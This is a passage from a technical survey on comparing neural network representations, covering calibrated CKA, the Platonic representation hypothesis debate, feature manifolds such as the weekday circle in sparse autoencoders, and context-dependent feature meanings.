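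7. Report the calibrated score (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

The p-value is (b + 1) / (K + 1), where b is the number of shuffled results at least as high as T. An analyst who chose a single pair of layers in advance can follow the same steps but skip the search for the highest score.

In the noisy example with a true CKA of 0.25, shuffling would give a threshold of about 0.5. The calibrated score would then be (0.62 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or roughly 0.25, which matches the true value.

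The method relies on the inputs being interchangeable. If the test set contains ten headlines from each of a hundred newspapers, two networks' similarity structures could match merely because both networks distinguish the newspapers. To rule this out, an analyst has to shuffle headlines only within each newspaper.

### Whether networks converge as they grow

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they are trained on different data, objectives and kinds of input. Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as most similar. Better language models shared more of each item's 10 nearest neighbours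 with the vision models. They had found only a weak trend with linear CKA.

Gröger and colleagues repeated this experiment with calibrated scores. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | After calibration |
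|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the global measures largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which is sensitive to the distances between close inputs, showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

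All 204 pairs were more similar than shuffled ones by both kinds of measure, so the networks share some global structure. The calibrated scores don't show this structure becoming more similar as models improve, although the correlation for linear CKA is still 0.45.

Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, yet it had a trend of 0.65 before calibration, so calibration must have removed something else. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation. The highest observed score and the highest shuffled score may come from different layers, since shuffling favours layers with a high effective dimension.

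Suppose a middle layer has a score of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10, while a late layer has a score of 0.35 and a chance level of 0.30. The highest observed score is 0.40 and the highest shuffled score is about 0.30, so calibration gives (0.40 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.14. Calibrating the middle layer alone would give 0.33. If the late layer's chance level rose to 0.38 in a larger model, the calibrated maximum would fall to 0.03, even though agreement in the middle layer hadn't changed.

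For the LLaMA models, Shi, Han and colleagues found that calibrating the maximum CKA changed its trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of each model on its own. When they chose a middle or final layer in advance, calibrated CKA still trended upward. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their objection doesn't affect the result for nearest neighbours, whose chance level is the same in every layer.

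### Neighbours, trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) had raised a different objection a month earlier, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. Nearest-neighbour comparison is local and considers only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and compares numerical values. The contrast that Gröger and colleagues found could come from either difference.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. An analyst can build it by going through all pairs from nearest to farthest and adding a link whenever it joins two separate groups. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

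They then made both measures sensitive to distance. A shared neighbour or link no longer counts as 1 but as

exp(−|log a − log b| / t),

where a and b are its lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. The number t sets the tolerance. If two lengths differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 for t = 1, as 0.39 for t = 0.1, and as less than 0.0001 for t = 0.01.

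You et al. applied these measures to the same numbers of language and vision models, again 204 pairs, and used the calibration of Gröger et al. throughout. When the measures ignored distances, agreement generally rose with model size for both trees and neighbours. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. Requiring similar distances reduced both scores.

| Distance tolerance t | Nearest-neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
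|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter requirement inevitably lowers the score, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Their more important finding is that the rise with model size also flattened. Local and global agreement differed clearly only under very strict requirements. At t = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs still agreed more than chance about neighbours, compared with 40.2% for trees. The pattern was similar for 143 pairs of video and language models.

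The two teams agree that networks increasingly share the same neighbours for each input, and that the distances between inputs converge much less, if at all. They disagree about why the trend in CKA disappeared. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to CKA's global scale, while You and colleagues attribute it to CKA's dependence on distances.

The spanning tree is a weak test of global structure, however, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. In the example with four inputs, all three links are nearest-neighbour links, so the tree adds nothing to the comparison of neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but with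 no established trend with model size. The strong correlation between the two scores is therefore unsurprising, and the evidence that global agreement grows is weak.

Shi, Han and colleagues suggest ordering such tests by strength. If two networks agree on all distances between inputs, they also agree on the order of those distances, and if they agree on the order, they agree on every input's neighbours and on the spanning tree. The reverse doesn't hold, and neither the neighbours nor the tree determines the other. By this ordering, the Platonic hypothesis is one of the strongest possible claims, but its original evidence comes from one of the weakest tests. The ordering applies only to exact agreement. In the example with two groups of texts, agreement is nearly perfect by a strong test but completely absent by a weaker one.

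### How close a neighbour has to be

How similar an input is to its nearest neighbour can also depend on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a red sports car may be just another vehicle, while among a million it may be the same car from the same angle.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in *Back into Plato's Cave*, mainly with the vision model DINOv2 and a language model from the OpenLLaMA family. They kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The two models shared 13.5% of their 10 nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 candidates, but only 0.8% when there were 15 million. The smaller share was still far above chance, but most close neighbours differed between the models.

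Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but arrange the items within each category differently. They also consider the neighbourhood agreement that remained after calibration to be coarse, because 10 neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is about 1% of the collection.

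Shi, Han and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to this change of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the collection grows. On balance, this supports the distinction between coarse and fine agreement. Agreement doesn't always fall in a larger collection, since pairs of models for the same kind of input, such as two vision models, continued to agree as the collections grew.

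Two other results from Koepke and colleagues weaken the case for convergence. When they repeated the original experiment with more recent language models, the rise in agreement levelled off. Agreement also fell when a picture could have more than one valid caption. Since most of the studies above use the same small set of Wikipedia pictures and older open models, their trends may not extend to current systems.

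### Dependence on the test data

A similarity score describes two networks on a particular set of inputs. Two vision models might arrange photographs of animals in the same way and medical scans in very different ways. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image data sets. They calculated CKA for every pair of models on each data set, then correlated the scores between data sets to see whether pairs that were relatively similar on one were also relatively similar on another.

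The average correlation was 0.756, so the ranking of pairs carries over fairly well between data sets. At that correlation, scores on one data set still leave about 43% of the variation in scores on another unexplained. The scores themselves often changed considerably. Medical images and photographs of aircraft were the least consistent with other data.

The consistency of the similarities depended most on the training objective and less on the type and size of the network. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities, even when compared with other kinds of model. Similarities were least consistent between models trained to classify images and models trained to match images with text. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained on labels or captions build their representations around the categories they have learned, and that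 these representations may not suit pictures outside those categories.

This sample doesn't fully separate the effect of the training objective from that of the training data. For example, only image-text models were trained on the largest collections, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a well-known set of labelled images, were classifiers. Training a self-supervised model, a classifier and an image-text model of the same design on the same images would give a cleaner comparison.

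Models also didn't always need similar representations to perform similarly. On ImageNet-1k, which contains many kinds of objects, many pairs of models were accurate despite a low CKA. On data sets with a single subject, such as types of flower, accurate models tended to have similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied pictures allow several strategies to work, while telling closely related classes apart depends on a few details. Whether better models converge may therefore depend on the pictures used to test them.

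### What a high score leaves open

A high CKA can result from a single strong property. Suppose two networks share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has 99 other directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to those of the other network. With unlimited data, linear CKA is

100² / (100² + 99) = 0.99,

even though 99 of the 100 directions, and about half of the total variance, have nothing in common. Rare features can thus differ completely between two networks with an almost perfect score.

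Agreement can also come from the inputs themselves. If two headlines share most of their words, even networks that learned little beyond word frequencies may place them close together. The permutation test doesn't rule this out, because shuffling destroys every correspondence, including trivial ones. An analyst can use regression to remove the similarity already present in the raw inputs, or compare the score with that of untrained networks.

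Two networks can also have the same similarity structure but use it differently. Suppose both represent each headline by two numbers, one for tennis and one for England, with identical values. Every measure in this section would give a score of 1. But the next layer of the first network might use only the tennis number, to predict words such as "serve", while the next layer of the second uses only the England number, to predict place names.

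Networks can also behave alike when their internal representations don't match. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies in which this happened, as it did in Braun and colleagues' linear networks.

Stitching can show that one network can use another's representation, but to test whether both use a particular relation in the same way, an analyst has to intervene in each. For example, the analyst could move the vector for the Wimbledon headline partway towards the one for the French Open, run the remaining layers, and check whether both networks shift their predictions from London to Paris.

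## Similarity structure among the features themselves

The previous section compared inputs, but features can also be compared with one another. For example, "tennis" may be closer to "badminton" than to "algebraic geometry". Two features can be close because their directions have a high cosine similarity, because they tend to be active together, or because changing either one has a similar effect on the output. The earlier rules for matching features use these same relations, but this section applies them to different features of the same model.

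Suppose a dictionary has a unit for each day of the week and one for "starts with a capital letter", and the directions for the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle.

| Pair | Directions | Active together | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | fairly close (cosine 0.62) | never on the same token | similar (both make "morning" more likely) |
| Monday and capital letter | nearly perpendicular | whenever "Monday" is active | different |

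A map of features based on their directions would put the Monday feature next to the Tuesday feature, while a map based on which features are active together would put it next to the capital-letter feature. Anyone who calls two features neighbours therefore has to state which relation they are using.

### Features that form a shape

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature is represented by a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need several dimensions. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, and so would a "breed of dog" feature with a separate direction for each breed. A circle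 is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to two values and no single line contains most of its points.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of existing SAEs by cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results along their principal components. In one group from a GPT-2 SAE, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Two other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months. The GPT-2 day, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues couldn't explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

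Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle, with 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation vector for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, about as many as by guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for arithmetic.

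### How an SAE tiles a circle

Suppose activation vectors are spread around a circle of radius 1. Four SAE units with directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can rebuild every point exactly. For example, a point at 30 degrees is 0.87 times the first direction plus 0.5 times the second. Its total activation is 1.37, while a point exactly on a unit's direction needs only 1. An SAE that penalizes total activation can therefore get a lower penalty with more directions.

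Let n units be evenly spaced around a circle, with an angle of δ radians between neighbours. Two neighbouring units rebuild any point between them. If the point is at angle θ past the first unit, the first activates at strength sin(δ − θ)/sin δ and the second at sin θ/sin δ. The average total activation over the circle is 2 tan(δ/2)/δ.

| Units | Angle between neighbours | Average total activation |
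|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |

Each unit now responds only to an arc around its own direction, so together the units tile the circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on this kind of circle and saw such tiles form. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.) The loss fell gradually as they added units, although a real encoder can only approximate the ideal strengths.

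Rotating all the tiles together doesn't change the average total, so the seed can determine where they end up. If a second run places eight tiles halfway between those of the first, each direction has a cosine of 0.92 with its nearest counterpart, which passes the usual threshold of 0.7. But the activations of the matched units have a similarity of only 0.73. The earlier formula for the removal rule then gives an error of 2 − 2 × 0.92 × 0.73, or about 0.65, which is above the limit of 0.25. The two runs would therefore agree when compared by direction but not when compared by the effect of removing a unit.

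The circular order stays the same because both dictionaries reconstruct the same activation vectors. If Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday in the network, it also lies between them in every accurate reconstruction. Neighbouring units also cover overlapping arcs of the circle, so an analyst can follow the overlaps from one unit to the next and recover the order of the days, perhaps in reverse.

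Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this freedom explains some of the instability of SAE features. But the freedom exists only if the vectors fill the shape. If the weekdays form seven tight clusters, seven units centred on them need a total activation of 1 per day. Rotating those units by half the gap between clusters raises the total to 1.11, so different runs should tend to find the same seven units.

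### When one shape uses up the dictionary

If tiling a common shape more finely keeps reducing the loss, a large SAE might use its units on that shape instead of on rare features. To work out when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume that each unit serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1 + α), and giving it n units leaves a loss proportional to n^−β.

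In the best allocation, one more unit saves the same amount wherever it goes. The number of units for feature i is then proportional to i^−γ, where

γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If β < α, γ is above 1 and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite. The most common feature then gets a fixed share of the units however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features with at least one unit grows only as N^(1/γ), where N is the dictionary size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many units would cover only about five times as many features. If β > α, the number of features covered grows in proportion to N.

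A single shape can cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common feature was a shape and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary of 100 million units covered only 3 million features when β was far below α.

It's unclear whether real SAEs meet this condition. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions, with vectors of equal length. When they let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two units per dimension, which would be four units for a circle. A simple cutoff can't isolate an arc if the length varies. A unit that activates above a reading of 0.7 covers 45 degrees on either side of its direction for vectors of length 1 and 70 degrees for vectors of length 2, and never activates for vectors of length 0.5.

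The vectors that form GPT-2's weekday circle vary in length, which suggests that such shapes won't take up an SAE's whole dictionary. But the experiments with varying lengths used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE might continue to tile these shapes, because doubling a vector hardly changes which units TopK selects if the offsets are small.

The value of α is even less certain. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues found that activation frequency falls as a power of rank, with an exponent between 0.57 and 0.74, and they took this to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative, and β could not be below it. The frequencies of dictionary units may also differ from those of the network's features, so these measurements can't determine α.

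Units that form a very fine tiling should have almost identical directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such units in Gemma 2 2B. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 units had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the dictionary they inspected, those neighbours never activated. An SAE for the image network Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these may be duplicates rather than a fine tiling.

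### Whether real SAEs keep a shape together

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways to represent a shape. In capture, a small fixed group of units represents every point on the shape. In shattering, the units divide the shape into nearly separate pieces. In dilution, many units overlap and no small group accounts for the shape.

In artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, a low sparsity level k led to shattering and a high one to dilution, with the best capture near k = 4. Five types of SAE trained on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B needed far more units to rebuild shapes such as the weekdays or the colours than those shapes had dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, some units responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. An analyst who looked at only one of these units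 could easily miss that it belongs to a timeline.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways to find the units that belong to one shape. They took the three most relevant units each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Neither the cosines of the directions nor the correlations of the activations separated the three groups. A better method was an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if unit i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

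p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of units. The number hᵢ accounts for how often unit i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining link between units i and j. A positive J means that they tend to be active together, and a negative one means that they exclude each other. "Monday" and "Tuesday" could therefore belong to the same group because they are never active on the same token.

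Applied to a full dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. But the comparison of methods used only nine units, and Engels and colleagues found their weekday circles by clustering by cosine similarity. Analysts can therefore find some shapes from how close the directions are, but shouldn't expect to find all of them this way. Bhalla and colleagues consider their own grouping method an unreliable workaround, because units that respond to several things blur the groups.

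### Whether different models share the relations

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether two models arrange their features in similar ways. They ran the same text through both models and paired each unit in one model's dictionary with the unit in the other's whose activations correlated most with its own. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several units shared a partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

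Lan and colleagues then compared the directions within each dictionary using two measures. One was RSA, applied here to distances between features instead of inputs. The other was singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the weighted sums that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations. SVCCA tolerates stretching, while RSA depends on the order of the distances. As a control, they shuffled the pairs.

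For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. The two models thus share much of the linear structure among the selected features, but the distances between those features are only weakly correlated across the models.

Shuffling the whole dictionary is a weak control, because a broad division between, say, names and verbs would be enough to beat it. Lan and colleagues therefore also shuffled pairs within groups of related features. The table shows SVCCA scores for one pair of layers from Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M and another from Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B.

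| Group | Pythia | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

All of these differences except the one for countries in Gemma (p = 0.07) were statistically significant. The result applies to features that match well, since removing poorly matched pairs raised the scores considerably. The compared models also came from the same families and used the same tokenizer, so the shared structure could partly reflect how the same words relate to one another in similar training text.

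*SharedSAE* overcomes the tokenizer restriction by aligning stretches of text across four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. When units were selected separately for each model, their activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of SAEs that were trained separately and then matched. Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards reconstructing one model's vectors from another's activations. The result covers only individual features, but because each shared unit has its own direction in every model, one could compare the angle between "Monday" and "Tuesday" across all four without a matching step.

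### Testing a claimed shape

Seven days can go around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and the direction of travel. A random arrangement would therefore match the calendar with a probability of 1 in 360. If the analyst searches four planes for a circle, the probability rises to about 1 in 90, so the control should repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, as with the search over layers. Twelve months have about 20 million orders, so luck is a much weaker explanation for a match.

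An analyst can test whether a group of features lies close together by comparing the group with random units from the same dictionary. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) did this for features of informal language that recurred across languages. At one layer, their directions had an average cosine of 0.065 with one another, compared with 0.0007 within a random sample of 1,000 units. The features were closer together than the random units, but their directions were still nearly perpendicular.

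Testing a probe on held-out concepts helps rule out a circle created by the fitting procedure. The average vectors of seven days generally span six dimensions, so a linear probe with access to all six can place the days on a circle in any order, even alphabetically. A better test is to fit the probe to six days and check whether it places the seventh in the gap. Engels and colleagues limited their probe to five dimensions, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. More convincingly, interventions on the weekday questions worked nearly as well with the plane they had found by clustering SAE directions as with a probe fitted to those questions.

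Interventions can also test whether the points between days on the circle have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a weekday slightly towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion.

Moving the weekday's activation vector around the circle in equal steps at an early layer changed the output little near each day and quickly between days, so the model behaved as if there were seven separate states. Small changes to the vector had the least effect on a late layer when the vector lay along one of seven spokes, one for each day.

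Clock times shifted the weekday vectors by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the weekday vector halfway towards its neighbour changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a separate "late–early" direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either, since it mostly moved the vectors towards the circle's centre.

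Bhalla and colleagues had seen the output change smoothly when they moved between days in the same model. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar when they intervened near the output, where few layers remain that could turn a gradual change into a step. A smooth response at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a continuous variable.

The evidence for seven states also has limits. Part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the scores the model gives to the weekday names as possible next words, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark natural states. Days are discrete, so continuous features such as colours or temperatures may behave differently. Engels and colleagues' arithmetic results are compatible with spokes, because an intervention can move a vector from one day's state to another's even if nothing meaningful lies between them.

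### Clusters that come from the plot or the text

Many pictures of feature clusters use UMAP, a method that compresses thousands of dimensions into two while trying to keep neighbours together. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, warn that it can separate similar features and group dissimilar ones. In one example from Gemma 2 2B, UMAP distorted the distance between two music-album features that were nearest neighbours in the full space. They therefore added a graph that covers the features with small balls in the full space and links any two balls that share a feature. The graph still depends on ball size, so an analyst should check that a cluster remains when the size changes.

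Plots of principal components are easier to interpret because they only project the vectors onto a plane, and projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them. A visible gap between two clusters is real, but two points that overlap may be far apart. For either kind of plot, an analyst who claims that features are close should measure their distance in the full space.

The training text is harder to rule out as a cause. Neighbouring days often appear together in phrases such as "Monday and Tuesday", and Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in training data can produce circles. The Ising model doesn't rule out this cause, because two topics that often occur together can have a positive link without forming a shape. A circle that comes from word statistics is still a property of the representation, but it may play no part in the model's reasoning about dates. An analyst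 could build vectors from word counts alone and check whether they form the same circle.

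## Features whose meaning changes with context

A direction labelled "tennis" or "Monday" may not have that meaning in every text, although analysts usually assume it does. The label can fail for at least three reasons. First, the analyst may have inspected the direction on too narrow a data set and missed, for example, that a "tennis" unit also responds to leases in legal documents. Second, other features active at the same time may change the feature's effect on the output. The "tennis" unit might raise the probability of the word "Wimbledon" only when an "England" feature is also active. Third, the preceding text may change what the model's activation vectors encode. In a conversation where the speakers use tennis as a code word for a burglary, the unit might come to stand for the burglary.

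### A neuron with a different meaning in each data set

Analysts often label a unit by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model, and represented each sentence by one vector of 768 numbers from the model's last layer.

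The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking objects out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have given the neuron a clear label, but a different one for each list.

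Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the sentences that most activated a neuron or direction, or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the model uses the direction.

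Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the vectors are arranged. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along any direction in a collection therefore usually seem to share a concept, which might be tennis in sports news and leases in legal documents. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there.

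A few directions did keep a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, this trend appeared for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It appeared in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but if the collections were independent, chance would produce such agreement in fewer than one in ten million pairs.

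*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid this problem by studying neurons that each promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently, and by using prompts from at least two parts of a diverse text collection. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

A probe can similarly fail on text unlike the text it was trained on. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a probe on three-line reconstructions of conversations to read a model's decision about whether to intervene. The probe performed near chance on complete conversations, even though the decision could be read from those too. This differs from the earlier problem of an SAE trained on unsuitable text because the probe's direction stays fixed and only the test text changes.

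### Effects that depend on the other active features

Even a feature with a constant meaning can have different effects in different texts. Suppose a later layer makes "Wimbledon" more likely when the features for England and tennis are both active, and "Lord's" more likely when the features for England and cricket are both active. Removing the England feature then lowers the score for "Wimbledon" in a text about tennis and the score for "Lord's" in a text about cricket. Treated as vectors of changes in the output scores, these two effects are orthogonal.

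In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same SAE feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change Δ in the scores of all possible next tokens. This works like the removal rule for matching features, except that it starts from the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, so the SAE's own errors don't affect the comparison. Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same direction at that layer, so any change in the direction of Δ across contexts must arise in later layers.

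They then scaled each Δ to length one and averaged the cosines between all pairs. A feature with one consistent effect would score close to 1. The England feature would score about 0.5 on a large set of texts split equally between tennis and cricket, because half of the pairs would have a cosine of 1 and half a cosine of 0. Its effects would still fit in a plane, so Hoang and colleagues also looked for effects that vary within a few dimensions.

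They distinguish two roles, with names borrowed from programming. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature is tied to an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying the word that followed the last occurrence of a phrase. To find value-like features, they looked for units that could change a city's country in the model's answers without changing its other attributes. To find pointer-like features, they looked for units active in at least 90% of the examples of a task, such as copying from random sequences or applying rules about invented categories.

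| Features | Tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse or no recognised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, three SAE types together | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

Only about 0.2% of the value-like features had one consistent direction. (A few features not counted in the last three columns had other shapes. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.)

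Features with inconsistent effects can still be important. In one task, the model had to pick out certain words and give the label the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine pointer-like TopK features together reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left its accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A feature can have inconsistent effects without changing its meaning. A feature that helps to copy a word should affect the score for "apple" when the word is "apple" and the score for "car" when it is "car". *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a direction with this kind of constant role. Its prompts give two facts, such as that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, and then ask about one of the two people. The difference between the activation vectors for the two questions kept nearly the same direction when the names changed,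 with average cosines of 0.88 to 0.93, but reversed when the two facts swapped places. The direction therefore encodes whether the question concerns the person mentioned first or second, not who that person is.

The evidence on value-like features is harder to interpret. The selection procedure picked 12,900 units from the ReLU dictionary, about a fifth of the total, and it's unlikely that so many represent countries. The contexts also differed in both wording and active features, so the results can't isolate the influence of one feature on another. An analyst could isolate it by keeping the text fixed and measuring whether the effect of removing one feature changes when another is switched on or off.

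### Geometry that forms while the model reads

The relations between features can also change within a single prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long sequence of words produced by repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour on the grid. The prompt never showed the grid, and the words' ordinary meanings were unrelated to their positions on it.

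To follow the geometry, they averaged each word's activation vectors over the latest 50 tokens and computed

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. As the sequence grew, E fell and the first two principal components came to show the grid. The model's predictions improved rapidly shortly after E reached its minimum. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, but by layer 26 they were at nearly opposite points, as the ring required.

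Park and colleagues got a different result with the days of the week, which their prompt arranged on a ring in an order that conflicted with the calendar. The calendar circle remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough text, the model still learned to follow the new order. The context added new relations among the days without erasing the old ones, so an analyst who looked only at the first two components would have missed the change.

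A model may form such a geometry without being able to use it elsewhere. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models predicted valid next words when they continued the sequence directly, but did much worse when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply. The geometry was about equally good in both cases.

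Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word. Accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40%, but some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. A new pattern of distances is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the model's computation uses a new meaning for a word.

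### Methods that ignore the order of tokens

Standard SAEs treat each token separately. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that using the usual training loss amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and that the number of features needed doesn't depend on position.

Their measurements contradict both. In two language models, the effective number of dimensions of the activation vectors rose steadily along the text, and the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the next one. Because the number of dimensions rises, a fixed sparsity level may suit the start of a document but be too low for the end. A level that is too low makes an SAE blend features, so the SAE might give good units for early tokens and mixtures for late ones.

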